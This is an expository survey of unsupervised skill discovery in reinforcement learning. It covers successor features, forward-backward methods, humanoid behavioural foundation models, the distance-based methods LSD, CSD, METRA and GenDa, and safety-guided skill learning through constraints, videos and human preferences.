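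The older version uses *successor features*. Someone chooses a few features of the state, such as a robot's forward speed and body height, and the agent learns to predict the discounted future total of each. Suppose leaning forward gives a speed total of 40 and a height total of 25, while standing tall gives 5 and 35. If a task rewards only speed, leaning forward is worth 40 and standing tall 5. If the reward is speed plus four times height, leaning forward is worth 140 and standing tall 145. The agent can compute these values for any weighting of the features without further training. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) describes this as computing the values of a set of basic rewards, and of their combinations, ahead of time.

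The future totals depend on what the robot does afterwards, so these methods train a family of policies. Each policy takes the weights z as an input and learns to choose the action with the highest value for those weights. Because z specifies a reward, a person can work out the right z for a task without trying out the skills, whereas in DIAYN z is an arbitrary label whose meaning emerges during training.

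In the geometric picture, the agent prepares for a continuous range of arrows, which represent rewards, instead of a short list of corners. The range includes only rewards that are weighted sums of the features. With speed and height as the features, the agent can express "faster is better" but not "walk at one metre per second", because a weighted sum of the two cannot peak at an intermediate speed. Adding the square of the speed as a third feature would fix this. The designer now chooses the features instead of the behaviour, much as with the x-y prior.

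*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the error in predicting the features' future totals sets an upper bound on how much return the policy loses. The proof does not cover other rewards.

### Forward-backward methods

Touati and Ollivier's *forward-backward* method (2021) learns the features too. It starts from the *successor measure* M, which records how often, with discounting, the agent will visit each state after taking action a in state s. As *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, this is enough to value an action under any reward, because the agent can multiply each future state's share by its reward and add up the results. The full record is far too large to store for every state, action and policy, so the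 method approximates it with two networks:

M(s′ | s, a, z) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · μ(s′).

Here μ(s′) is the share of state s′ in the training data. The *forward* network F turns a state, an action and a policy label z into a vector of d numbers, and the *backward* network B does the same for a possible future state. Multiplying both sides by the reward and adding up over future states gives

value of action a ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r is the average of B(s′) · r(s′) over the training data.

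The reward now appears only in z_r, a vector of the same length as z, so the method trains each policy π_z to choose the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z. When a task arrives, the agent samples stored states, scores each with the new reward, averages their B vectors weighted by those scores, and runs the policy with the resulting z. To reach a given state, it uses that state's B vector as z. To imitate a recording, it averages the B vectors of the recorded states.

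*TD-JEPA* (2025) groups forward-backward methods with successor features, since most methods that respond to a new reward without further training learn policies for rewards that are linear in some learned features. A forward-backward agent therefore also loses whatever part of a reward its features cannot express. But a network learns those features, so the lost part is harder for a designer to identify.

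Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, calculated that an exact solution requires vectors with at least one number for every pair of a state and an action. For 10 states and 4 actions that is 40, which is small compared with the number of corners to cover, up to about a million. But a robot with continuous joint angles would need infinitely many. With fewer numbers than required, there are always some rewards for which the predicted value of the best policy is wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. Such an error does not always lead to a bad choice of action, but a good choice is no longer guaranteed.

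The method works best if a few numbers can summarise the successor measure well, which many researchers have assumed. Proutiere (2025) found in *Shift Before You Learn* that the full successor measure can't be summarised this way, but that it can be once the first few steps are left out. Proutiere reports that leaving them out improved performance on goal-reaching tasks.

Training is also difficult because F must predict where the policy will go while the policy uses F to choose its actions. Zheng and colleagues proved that this circular dependence breaks the standard argument that such algorithms converge, although they stress that the method might still converge. They tested it in an environment with three states and three actions, where the right answer can be computed exactly. After 100,000 training steps, the error in the successor measure had levelled off at about 0.04.

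Their alternative, *one-step* forward-backward, removes the loop because F predicts where the policy that collected the data would go, and that policy does not change during training. The new policies improve on it once. In the three-state test, the method's errors fell below one ten-millionth within 40,000 steps, though it had an easier target.

Across ten benchmark domains, the one-step version scored about 1.4 times as high as the original on average. The gain was largest on a four-legged robot, where the one-step version scored 645 and the original scored 246. It did slightly worse than the original on a walker, and on one task where a robot arm moves a cube, it scored 3 against 30 for HILP, a method that learns distances between states. In theory, improving on the data only once should be a serious handicap, so the one-step version's strong results suggest that the original method's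 training often falls well short of what its formulas allow.

### Humanoids and human motion

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) scales up the forward-backward method to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body with 69 action values. The researchers call it a *behavioral foundation model*, by analogy with language models, because it is trained once and can then respond to many different prompts. A prompt can be a reward, a pose to reach or a motion to copy.

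They did not rely on the unsupervised objective alone. Random exploration with such an unstable body mostly produces falls, and when the vectors have limited length, the method gives little basis for preferring one set of policies to another. They report that forward-backward models tend to collapse to a few policies that do poorly on the tasks people care about. Achiam and colleagues had a similar problem with their simulated toddler, which learned skills that were distinguishable but extremely unnatural.

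Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore added 8,902 recordings of human movement, about 29 hours in total, which contain body positions but no motor commands. Training works as follows:

1. The model converts each recording into a z by averaging the B vectors of its frames.
2. A discriminator receives a state and a z, and guesses whether the state came from the recording with that z or from the policy following it.
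3. The policy earns a reward for states that the discriminator mistakes for human ones, in addition to the usual forward-backward value, F · z.
4. Some of the z values used in training come from recordings, some from states the agent has visited, and some are random.

The discriminator here pulls each policy towards a piece of human behaviour, whereas the one in DIAYN pushes skills away from one another. Both terms in the policy's reward proved useful, because removing F · z made the model worse at copying motions as well as at maximising rewards.

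The table compares two sizes of the model with specialist agents that trained separately on each task.

| Test | 25 million parameters | 288 million parameters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 reward tasks | 152 | 180 | 250 |
| Success at reaching 50 poses | 48% | 66% | 98% |
| Success at copying unseen motions | 83% | 84% | 94% |

Reaching a pose shows the largest gap, but the general model needs only seconds to respond to a new reward.

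Tirinzoni and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare clips of the smaller model with clips of TD3, which was trained separately on each reward. On the reward tasks, viewers judged that the two succeeded about equally often, even though TD3 collected more reward. They found the smaller model more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 more human-like in 4%. A reward for moving forward does not specify how to move, and TD3 moved in ways that looked wrong to people. The recordings gave the smaller model a preference for human-like movement without anyone having to write it as a reward.

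Human recordings also limit what the model can do. Tirinzoni and colleagues removed every clip in which a person interacts with an object, and the model does poorly on tasks unlike the remaining clips, such as movements on the ground. Falling and standing sometimes look unnatural. The model also receives information only about its own body, so it could walk across a room but could not steer around a table. People no longer specify each behaviour, but their choice of recordings largely determines which behaviours the model performs well.

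*BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the same approach to humanoid control, again combining practice in simulation with unlabelled human motion. *P-BFM* (2026) adds terrain perception. Its z space does not encode terrain, so z specifies what the robot should do, and the policy uses its perception to adapt the movement to the ground.

The label "behavior foundation model" also covers systems that do not discover skills. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes one in the tradition of MaskedMimic and HOVER, which train a policy to follow partly hidden commands by learning from a more capable policy. People define those commands, such as target positions for body parts, so these systems extend the hand-designed interface.

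## Rewarding skills for distance travelled, 2022 to 2026

Maximising mutual information does not favour skills that travel far, and most earlier remedies added an exploration reward or changed the discriminator's input. From 2022, Seohong Park and various collaborators changed the objective itself to reward each skill for how far it travels in its own direction. Their three methods, LSD, CSD and METRA, share one reward formula but measure distance differently, and the choice of distance measure largely determines what the robot learns to do.

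### A reward for displacement

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, started from VIC, in which a network guesses the skill from the first and last states of an episode. They made each skill z a vector, usually of two numbers, and used a network φ to map every state to a point in a learned space with the same number of dimensions. The guess is the displacement φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) from the first state to the last. If guessing errors follow a normal distribution, VIC's objective is, apart from constants, the average of

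(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z − ½‖φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)‖².

The first term grows as the state moves further in the direction z. The second penalises long displacements, so the best score goes to a displacement that exactly equals z. A tiny movement of a knee can achieve this if φ magnifies knee angles enough. LSD drops the penalty and keeps the first term, which splits into a reward for each step from s to s′:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

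LSD requires ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of states x and y, so two states are never further apart in the learned space than in the original state space. Without this Lipschitz constraint, which gives the method its name, training could increase the reward just by scaling up φ's outputs, with no change in the agent's behaviour.

If a robot's state is just its position on the floor in metres and φ is that position, the skill z = (1, 0) means "go east". A step of half a metre east earns 0.5, a step of 0.3 metres east and 0.4 north earns 0.3, and half a metre back west earns −0.5. Standing still earns zero. Walking ten metres east earns 10 in total, while pacing back and forth earns nothing overall.

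If the state also includes joint angles, a skill that holds a distinctive pose can earn a little distance reward for getting into the pose, but earns zero at every step after that. In DIAYN, one of two perfectly recognisable skills earns 0.69 at every step, whether it stands or walks. On the 10 × 10 grid, the diagonal skill earns a total distance reward of 7.1 if it walks to a corner five cells away in each direction, compared with 0.7 if it stops after one cell.

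When skills are a numbered list, the agent can earn this reward without learning different skills. Suppose two skills are coded as (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the agent ignores its skill and always runs to the same place 10 metres away, φ can map that run to a displacement of (7.1, 7.1), and the agent earns 7.1 under either skill. Park and colleagues prevented this by using codes that average to zero, such as (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so that a shared destination earns nothing on average.

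When each skill was a pair of numbers, LSD taught a simulated ant to walk far in almost every direction. Its skills covered more of the floor than those of DIAYN and DADS, even when those methods had the x-y prior. With 16 discrete skills, the ant learned five ways of walking, six of rotating and two of flipping, but the other three skills were still static poses.

The learned space also let the agent do some later tasks without further training. To reach a goal g, the agent sets z to the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) and updates it at every step. On a task with several goals in a row, this rule outperformed a high-level policy trained on the task's reward.

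### What is easy to move

When each skill is a pair of numbers, φ has to discard most of the state, and the reward is highest when it keeps whatever the agent can change furthest. LSD measures change by straight-line distance, in which a unit of any variable counts the same. Metres and radians therefore need a common scale, set by hand or by a rule, and LSD's results depend on that scale.

*Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) showed that when LSD was given the full state of a simulated robot arm with an object within reach, it learned to wave the arm about and ignored the object. By this measure, moving only the hand by 0.3 metres changes the state by 0.3, while pushing a cup along with it changes the state by 0.42, a small gain for a much harder behaviour. The LSD paper had reported good results with this type of arm, but only after restricting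 φ to the object's position, a hand-made choice much like the x-y prior.

CSD, the 2023 method, replaces straight-line distance with a measure of how unusual a change is. A second network learns to predict the next state from the current one, along with the typical spread around the prediction. For a single variable, the distance is

d = ((actual value − predicted value) / typical spread)².

Suppose the hand's position typically varies by 0.05 metres per step and the cup's by 0.005. An unexpected movement of 0.05 metres then counts as 1 for the hand and 100 for the cup. As the agent gets better at moving the cup, the cup's position varies more, so the same movement counts for less and moving something else becomes more rewarding. This measure need not be a proper distance, but Park and colleagues proved that the constraint on φ automatically converts it into one that is never larger than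 the original measure.

In a simulated kitchen, CSD assigned a large distance to the sliding cabinet at first and a smaller one once the agent could open it. The agent then moved on to the kettle and the microwave. With 16 skills, CSD completed an average of 10 of the kitchen's 13 tasks without any task reward, compared with four for DIAYN, two for LSD and none for DADS. Rescaling LSD's variables by how much they usually vary did not reproduce CSD's success with the robot arm.

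CSD rewards rare changes on the assumption that they are worth making. This works well in a kitchen where the rare changes are opening things and lifting kettles, but CSD would reward knocking the kettle over just as highly if that were equally rare. Park and colleagues also warn that CSD may miss slow skills, since it still favours large changes, and they did not test it on images.

### Counting steps

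Straight-line distance is a poor guide when the agent sees only camera images, because the difference between two images has little to do with how far apart the scenes are. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) instead uses *temporal distance*, the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one state to another. This number depends on how the environment works, not on how its states are represented.

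They also gave the reward formula a more principled basis, the *Wasserstein dependency measure*:

1. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the skill-state pairs that actually occur and the pairs that would occur if skills and states were unrelated. Park and colleagues replaced this divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the states are.
2. A standard theorem says that the Wasserstein distance equals the largest possible gap between the average score of real pairs and the average score of shuffled pairs. The scoring function f(s, z) can be anything that changes no faster than the distance allows.
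3. They chose the simple score f(s, z) = φ(s)·z and counted only the last state of each episode.
4. If the skills average to zero, the shuffled pairs contribute nothing. What remains is the average of (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, which is LSD's formula.

Step 4 also explains why LSD's numbered skills needed codes that average to zero. In this account, LSD maximised the same quantity but used straight-line distance.

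With temporal distance, the constraint applies only to states one step apart and requires ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ to be at most 1. States n steps apart can then be at most n apart in the learned space, since each step adds at most 1. If a robot can change any leg pose into any other in 20 steps but needs 500 steps to cross the floor, a two-dimensional φ gives far more reward when it represents floor position than when it represents leg pose. Park and colleagues compare this to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which it varies most.

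METRA therefore assumes that the value of reaching an outcome is proportional to the time it takes. Walking to a light switch can earn a reward of up to the number of steps it takes, but pressing the switch takes one step and can earn at most 1.

Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on a simulated ant and half-cheetah that received joint and position readings, and on a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen arm that received only 64-by-64-pixel images. Only METRA discovered varied ways for the four-legged robot and humanoid to move around. LSD did well with joint and position readings but failed with images. Pure exploration methods mostly produced chaotic movement and did not cover the floor even with the ant, probably because there are nearly endless combinations of joint angles to try.

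A high-level policy then learned to choose among the frozen skills, and METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on all five tasks. The agent could also head for a goal by following the direction from φ(s) to φ(g), as in LSD. With this rule, METRA beat LEXA, which trains a separate goal-reaching policy, on all five goal-reaching tasks.

These experiments used no x-y prior and did not end an episode when the robot fell. They did include one aid, a floor coloured so that the robot's location could be inferred from the image. On a plain floor, views from two places far apart could be almost identical, giving φ little information to distinguish them.

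### One-way journeys and repeated steps

Distance is symmetric in the space that φ maps to, so a is as far from b as b is from a. In the environment, the number of steps between two states often depends on the direction. Suppose a robot can drop off a ledge in one time step but needs 200 to walk back up a ramp. The top and bottom of the ledge are one step apart, so METRA must place them within 1 of each other. A skill that climbs the whole ramp then earns a total reward of at most 1 over its 200 steps.

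*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves in general that no symmetric distance can exactly represent the number of steps in both directions when the two differ. Park and colleagues had acknowledged this limit and suggested a direction-dependent distance, though they noted that movement in their test environments was mostly reversible. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) reviews several direction-dependent distances.

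*Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control* (2026) builds one by adding a directed part to a METRA-style distance. Apart from a scale factor, the distance from a to b is

The distance from a to b is ‖S(a) − S(b)‖ plus the largest increase from a to b in any of the learned quantities A₁, …, A_K. If none increases, the second term is zero.

If one of the learned quantities behaves like height and rises by 199 from the bottom of the ledge to the top, the distance up is 1 + 199 = 200 and the distance down is 1. The paper uses this distance to reach goals from recorded images, not to discover skills, so its effect on what METRA-like agents learn is still unknown.

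Rewarding straight lines in the learned space can also fail for repetitive movements such as walking. Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, tried to combine METRA with recordings of human motion and found that it could not represent walking. Their simulated humanoid observes its body from its own point of view but not its position in the room. After a full stride it is back in nearly the same pose, so φ(s_T) − φ(s₀) is about zero and the stride gets almost no reward. Adding the humanoid's position or a clock to the state made the results worse because these variables dominated the learned space. The team instead built their method on DIAYN, which bases its reward on which states the agent visits rather than how far it moves.

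In *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025), Park, Cho and colleagues, a separate team, argue that distance rewards teach an agent where to go but not how to move, and that METRA strongly prefers fast skills. Their method, PSD, trains a network to map states onto a circle. Each skill has a number L, which sets the circle's diameter, and the network learns to place states L steps apart at opposite points. The reward is highest when each step moves the agent 1/(2L) of the way round, so a full cycle takes 2L steps, or 20 steps when L = 10. PSD widens the range of L when the agent manages the current extremes and narrows it when the agent struggles, so the designer doesn't have to specify which rhythms the body can produce. The designer still decides that rhythm is worth learning, which is a sensible assumption for legs but less so for an arm that has to open a door once.

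### Was it still mutual information?

Researchers disagree about why METRA succeeded. Park and colleagues credit the move away from mutual information, which ignores how far apart states are. Their experiments show that METRA beats earlier methods, but METRA changed several things at once. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can a MISL Fly?* (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning) that mutual information can explain most of the gain. Levine and Eysenbach, who wrote DIAYN together, are on opposite sides of the dispute, as Levine co-wrote METRA and Eysenbach co-wrote this reply.

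Zheng and colleagues first examined how METRA trains φ. In theory, no single step may be longer than 1 in the learned space, but METRA enforces this with one adjustable penalty shared by all steps, which limits only their average squared length. After 20 million steps of training on the ant, that average was 0.988, but individual lengths varied and some exceeded 1. Distance in the learned space can therefore exceed the number of steps between two states.

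They then compared METRA's training loss with a known lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. Write x for φ(s′) − φ(s), the step in the learned space. The bound is

I(S,S′;Z) ≥ average of x·z − average of log (average of exp(x·z′) over random skills z′).

The first term is the quantity METRA maximises. The second discourages steps that also match other skills. For short steps, the second term is close to a constant times the squared length of the step x, which METRA's penalty also limits. With two-number skills and a step of length 1, the logarithm is 0.236 and the approximation gives 0.25. Zheng and colleagues conclude that METRA's φ approximately maximises a bound on mutual information. However, the match holds at only one penalty strength, and METRA adjusts the strength as it trains.

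Earlier methods reward the policy with both terms, but METRA uses only x·z. For steps that point exactly along a two-dimensional z, using both terms gives rewards of 0.76, 1.18 and 1.41 for lengths 1, 2 and 3, so each extra unit of length adds less reward. With x·z alone, the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Zheng and colleagues call the missing term "anti-exploration". They describe METRA's policy as maximising mutual information plus an exploration bonus, and prove that this sum is a lower bound on an *information bottleneck*, which is the information that transitions carry about the skill minus the information that x keeps about the transitions.

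This analysis led to a simpler method, *contrastive successor features* (CSF). CSF trains φ directly on the bound, multiplying the second term by five because that worked better, and keeps METRA's reward for the policy. Because that reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, CSF can train the policy with successor features.

Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on the ant with ten runs per version:

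- METRA covered as much floor as before when they replaced its loss for φ with the contrastive bound.
- CSF failed to discover skills when they put the second term back into the policy's reward.
- CSF also failed when they replaced the score (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z with a general network or with two other common formulas.

Across six environments, CSF performed about as well as METRA at covering space, reaching goals and providing skills for a high-level policy, though each method did better on some tasks.

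The experiments support Zheng and colleagues on φ, since good results evidently do not require a strict limit on step counts. They also support Park and colleagues, since maximising mutual information alone did not work. CSF needed both a reward that keeps growing with longer steps and a score based on displacement, the two features LSD introduced. The METRA paper had already noted that the general form of its objective resembles contrastive learning. The remaining disagreement is largely about what to call the objective, but it matters for theory because the worst-case guarantee of Eysenbach and colleagues applies to mutual information and not to the modified reward.

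### Separate regions instead of long journeys

Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, returned to a reward with no distance in it. Their method, SD3, trains a network to estimate d_z(s), how often skill z visits state s, and rewards each skill for visiting places that other skills do not:

r = log [ λ d_z(s) / (λ d_z(s) p(z) + Σ d_z′(s) p(z′)) ],

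where the sum covers the other skills and λ is a weight chosen by the designer. When λ is 1, the average reward is exactly the mutual information between skills and states. With two equally likely skills, a state that only one of them visits earns 0.69 for any λ. A state that both visit equally often earns 0 if λ is 1 and 0.29 if λ is 2. A higher λ therefore makes sharing less costly, and so reduces the pressure on each skill to retreat to a small private area.

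Skills can be separated even if each one stays in a single spot, so SD3 adds a bonus for states that the current skill has rarely visited. In a maze, skills trained without the bonus were easy to tell apart but did not spread out fully, while too large a bonus left the skills' end points scattered.

On the URLB benchmark, SD3 scored 77% and CIC 75%, while the distance methods METRA and CSD scored 61% and 55%. METRA did worst on the four-legged robot. After practicing with METRA, the robot scored 200 on the walking task, slightly less than the 229 it scored without any practice. After practicing with SD3, it scored 752.

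URLB and METRA's own experiments measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict. URLB trains one skill's network further on each task, while the METRA experiments froze the skills and combined them. A skill that runs as far as possible in one direction may be a useful building block for reaching goals but a poor starting point for learning a steady walk. SD3 also did poorly when λ was 1, which is further evidence against using pure mutual information.

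Dave and Rueckert combine the two approaches by keeping an information term and adding *maximum mean discrepancy*, another measure of how far the real skill-state pairs are from shuffled ones. This measure depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, so the choice of kernel determines which differences between skills count.

### Skills that work from anywhere

METRA learns slowly because it updates its networks only once for every 16 steps of experience on the four-legged robot and the humanoid. The METRA paper attributed this mainly to a basic learning algorithm. *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found a deeper cause in the stored experience.

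METRA saves each episode along with the skill that was running and reuses it many times, but the meaning of a skill changes as φ trains. Suppose an early episode ran east under skill (1, 0), and φ later shifts so that east corresponds to (0, 1). When the agent trains on that episode again, it learns that running east under (1, 0) earns nothing. More updates on the same data repeat this mistake, and the team found that the extra updates made earlier methods unstable.

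The GenDa method relabels each saved episode with the direction it travelled according to the current φ, which here is (0, 1). Relabelling creates a new loophole, because φ could send every episode in the same direction and every label would match perfectly. GenDa prevents this with a term that pushes the directions of different episodes apart.

The other problem is that METRA's policy receives the robot's full state, including its location on the floor. Every training episode starts at the same point, so the policy can come to depend on that location. Moving the starting point made the same skill produce quite different paths. GenDa gives the policy a compressed version of the state that leaves out what φ already represents, which is mostly the robot's location. In DADS, researchers had removed the location by hand.

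The team froze each method's skills and trained a high-level policy on them. The table gives the share of attempts that reached the goal, averaged over four runs.

| Task | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, usual start | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Humanoid, random start | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Four-legged robot, usual start | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
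| Four-legged robot, random start | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog, usual start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |

METRA's humanoid succeeded about half the time from its usual start and almost never from a random one. Its good coverage during practice had not shown how fragile its skills were. A version of GenDa that gave its policy the full state also covered a lot of ground in practice but struggled from random starts. With relabelling, GenDa reached 0.73 on the first task after only two million steps of practice, a higher result than METRA's. The earlier methods had failed entirely on the simulated dog, which has 38 action values.

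CSF did clearly worse than METRA on the four-legged robot, and its humanoid results varied widely between runs. This weakens the claim that the two methods are equivalent, although GenDa builds on METRA, so its developers may have tuned METRA more carefully than CSF.

Like METRA, GenDa rewards skills for maximising temporal distance. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this encourages large movements and hinders the small, precise ones needed to handle objects. They suggest letting each skill specify how far to move as well as in which direction, an idea they take from PSD.

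## Constraints, videos, preferences and language as guides to safer skills, 2023 to 2026

Large movements can also do damage, and none of the rewards described so far depends on whether a movement is harmful. A robot that rolls across a floor can cover as much ground as one that walks, and a discriminator can distinguish a fall from a crouch as easily as it can distinguish two gaits. From 2023, several groups tried to fix this by adding human judgement to skill discovery through written constraints, videos, comparisons, labels or prompts.

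### Harm earns the same reward

In *Do's and Don'ts*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran METRA on a simulated four-legged robot, which learned mainly to roll. In another test, they defined the left half of the robot's world as hazardous, and METRA's skills covered both halves.

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the area visited by METRA's skills was safe. For a simulated ant, only the northern quarter of the floor counted as safe, and 20% of the floor cells the skills visited were in that quarter. For a half-cheetah that was supposed to stay on the right half of its track, the figure was 48%. Chance would give roughly the same shares.

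A distance reward can even favour walking through a hazard in a skill's path, because going straight takes the robot further in a fixed number of steps than going round. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) therefore treats safety and discovery as conflicting objectives.

A high-level policy inherits the problem because it can only choose among the skills it has. If every skill for crossing the room involves rolling, the robot will roll to its target or stay where it is, even when the task penalises rolling.

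Hussonnois and colleagues tested this inheritance with a simulated point that moves around a circular room with four hazardous areas. They froze several sets of skills and trained a high-level policy on each, rewarding it only for reaching a random goal and giving it no information about the hazards.

| Skills available to the high-level policy | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
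| LSD, no human input | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD, which adds human preferences to LSD's reward | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences, which puts preferences before diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |
| DIAYN, no human input | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD's skills cut the safety cost almost in half, although the high-level policy was not trained to avoid the hazards. SMERL's skills were safer still, but they covered less of the room, and the policy using them missed nearly a third of the goals.

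### Writing the rule down

The most direct way to make skills safer is to write the constraints in advance. *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), by Sunin Kim and others, lets the user define safety constraints and trains a *safety critic*, a network that predicts how much the agent will break them from a given state onwards. Luan and colleagues describe the learning method as Lagrangian, meaning that it subtracts a weighted penalty for predicted violations from the agent's reward and raises the weight while violations continue. Suppose a step earns 0.8 for diversity and the critic predicts a violation of 0.5. With a weight of 1 the step is worth 0.3, but with a weight of 2 it is worth −0.2 and the agent does better elsewhere.

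Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, applied a constraint of this kind to a real Unitree A1 robot, which learned from five hours of its own experience. Their method, URSA, rewards forward speed and an upright body, so it is not reward-free. Its skills are different ways of moving forward. Each skill is a target for the robot's average posture, described by two numbers that a network computes from joint angles and torso height.

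URSA scores how upright the robot's body is and treats a state as safe if the score is above 0.7. Each step has a cost of 0.7 minus the score, and the discounted sum of future costs must not exceed zero for any skill. A learned weight λ between 0 and 1 sets the priority of this constraint. The task reward has a weight of at most 1 − λ, so at λ = 0.9 the robot does little except try to stay upright. URSA stores a posture as a target for later practice only if the robot was in a safe state.

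Because the costs are summed, time spent well balanced can offset a stumble. A step with a score of 0.9 has a cost of −0.2, and a step with a score of 0.5 has a cost of +0.2. In a second experiment, on following speed commands, the cost could not fall below zero, which prevents such offsetting.

Grillotti and colleagues then disabled single joints or whole legs. A search algorithm picked eight skills for the robot to try, one after another, and the robot kept the best. URSA did best in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones, although the real results come from only two runs. When whole legs failed in simulation, a rival method with eight near-optimal skills did better than URSA. These tests measure how far varied skills help a damaged robot, but they don't count falls, so they give little evidence of how well the constraint protected the robot. A person also had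 to bring the robot back whenever it left the training area.

Grillotti and colleagues suggest learning the safety boundary from data instead of defining it by hand, but this requires examples of both safe and unsafe behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) train an agent on recordings of runs that reach the goal and runs that deliberately break the constraints. They use skill discovery to collect both kinds. Because skill discovery doesn't avoid harmful behaviour, it can supply the unsafe recordings, at least in simulation, where collisions do no damage.

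Quessy and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. Agents with too few recordings often missed the goal. As training continued, their estimate of the safe region shrank until they judged every move unsafe and stayed at the start. On one navigation task, agents needed at least 125 recordings to avoid this, or 25 if they discarded recent runs of failures.

### Eight videos

Some behaviour is easier to show than to define. DoDont, by Kim and colleagues, normally starts from four videos of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour, with no record of the motor commands. A network learns from these videos to classify pairs of consecutive moments as wanted or unwanted. Its output p is close to 1 for wanted behaviour and close to 0 for unwanted.

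Kim and colleagues first used p in place of METRA's distance, so that an unwanted step could cover almost no distance in the learned space. The policy then received the signal late, because φ had to learn it first. They therefore moved p into the reward:

r = p(s, s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

A step that would earn 0.8 under METRA earns 0.72 if p is 0.9 and 0.08 if p is 0.1.

With running as the wanted behaviour and random motion as the unwanted one, the four-legged robot learned to run upright. It ran in all directions, although the videos showed only a few, so it was not simply copying them. With rolling and flipping as the unwanted behaviours, it ran and avoided both. When Kim and colleagues kept p from falling below 0.5, which removed most of the discouragement from the unwanted examples, the robot took much longer to learn to run.

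They also compared the videos with a hand-written reward that multiplied METRA's reward in the same way. The hand-written reward worked very well in the world with a hazardous left half, where the agent only has to stay on the right. It failed on the half-cheetah, where it combined a bonus for running with a penalty for flipping, because running forward sometimes triggered the penalty and interfered with learning to run. This is the paper's best evidence that example videos can work better than a hand-written reward.

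However, to film a robot running, Kim and colleagues first trained a separate agent on the true running reward for more than two million steps, so they had already solved the task with an ordinary reward before skill discovery began. For a simulated kitchen, they used an entire existing dataset as the wanted examples, rather than four videos. They acknowledge that footage from the robot's own environment is not readily available in real applications, and propose using general video instead.

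Multiplying the reward by p also has a weakness, because an unwanted step can lose its reward but never incurs a penalty. A skill that crosses a narrow hazard loses only the reward for the steps inside it, so crossing is still the better option if going around would lose more.

### Preferences and the size of α

HaSD, the method of Hussonnois and colleagues, can make a step cost something. It shows a person two stretches of behaviour and asks which is better. A reward model then learns to predict the answers, using

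P(first is preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two stretches. If the totals are 2 and 1, it predicts that the person will choose the first stretch 73% of the time. The questions continue during training, so people can judge new behaviours as they appear.

The agent's reward is the model's reward, multiplied by a weight α, plus LSD's reward for distance:

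r = α · r_preference + (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

Suppose that walking straight through a hazard earns 1.0 per step for distance and −1 from the preference model, while going around it earns 0.8 and +0.5. The total for each route depends on α.

| α | Through the hazard | Round it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The agent goes round the hazard once α exceeds about 0.13. A much larger α reduces diversity, because a strong preference can override the skill variable. Suppose a skill is meant to go west, so its distance reward is 1 for a step west and −1 for a step east, and the preference model gives 3 for a step east and nothing for a step west. At α = 0.2, the total reward is 1 for west and −0.4 for east, so the skill still goes west. At α = 1, the total is 1 for west and 2 for east, and every skill goes east.

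Hussonnois and colleagues saw this trade-off in the circular room. At α = 0 the skills covered the whole room, hazards included, and as α rose they kept to the safe areas but covered less. Most of their experiments used α = 0.2. A second version of the method gives α to the policy as an input and trains it on five values from 0 to 1, so that a user can choose the balance after training. It worked well for values between these but not for values outside the range.

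They warn that α must never be negative, because the agent then discovers skills contrary to human values. In the table's first row, a negative α makes the hazard more attractive than it was with no human input. A model of what people dislike can steer an agent toward those things as well as away from them, depending on the sign of α.

Almost all of the preferences were simulated with a hand-written formula, which in the circular room rewarded travelling far and subtracted 1 for each step in a hazard. In a single test with human judgements, Hussonnois and colleagues spent an hour giving 1,400 preferences themselves and trained the reward model on those. The results were similar but noisier. With only 40 simulated preferences, HaSD was no better aligned than plain LSD.

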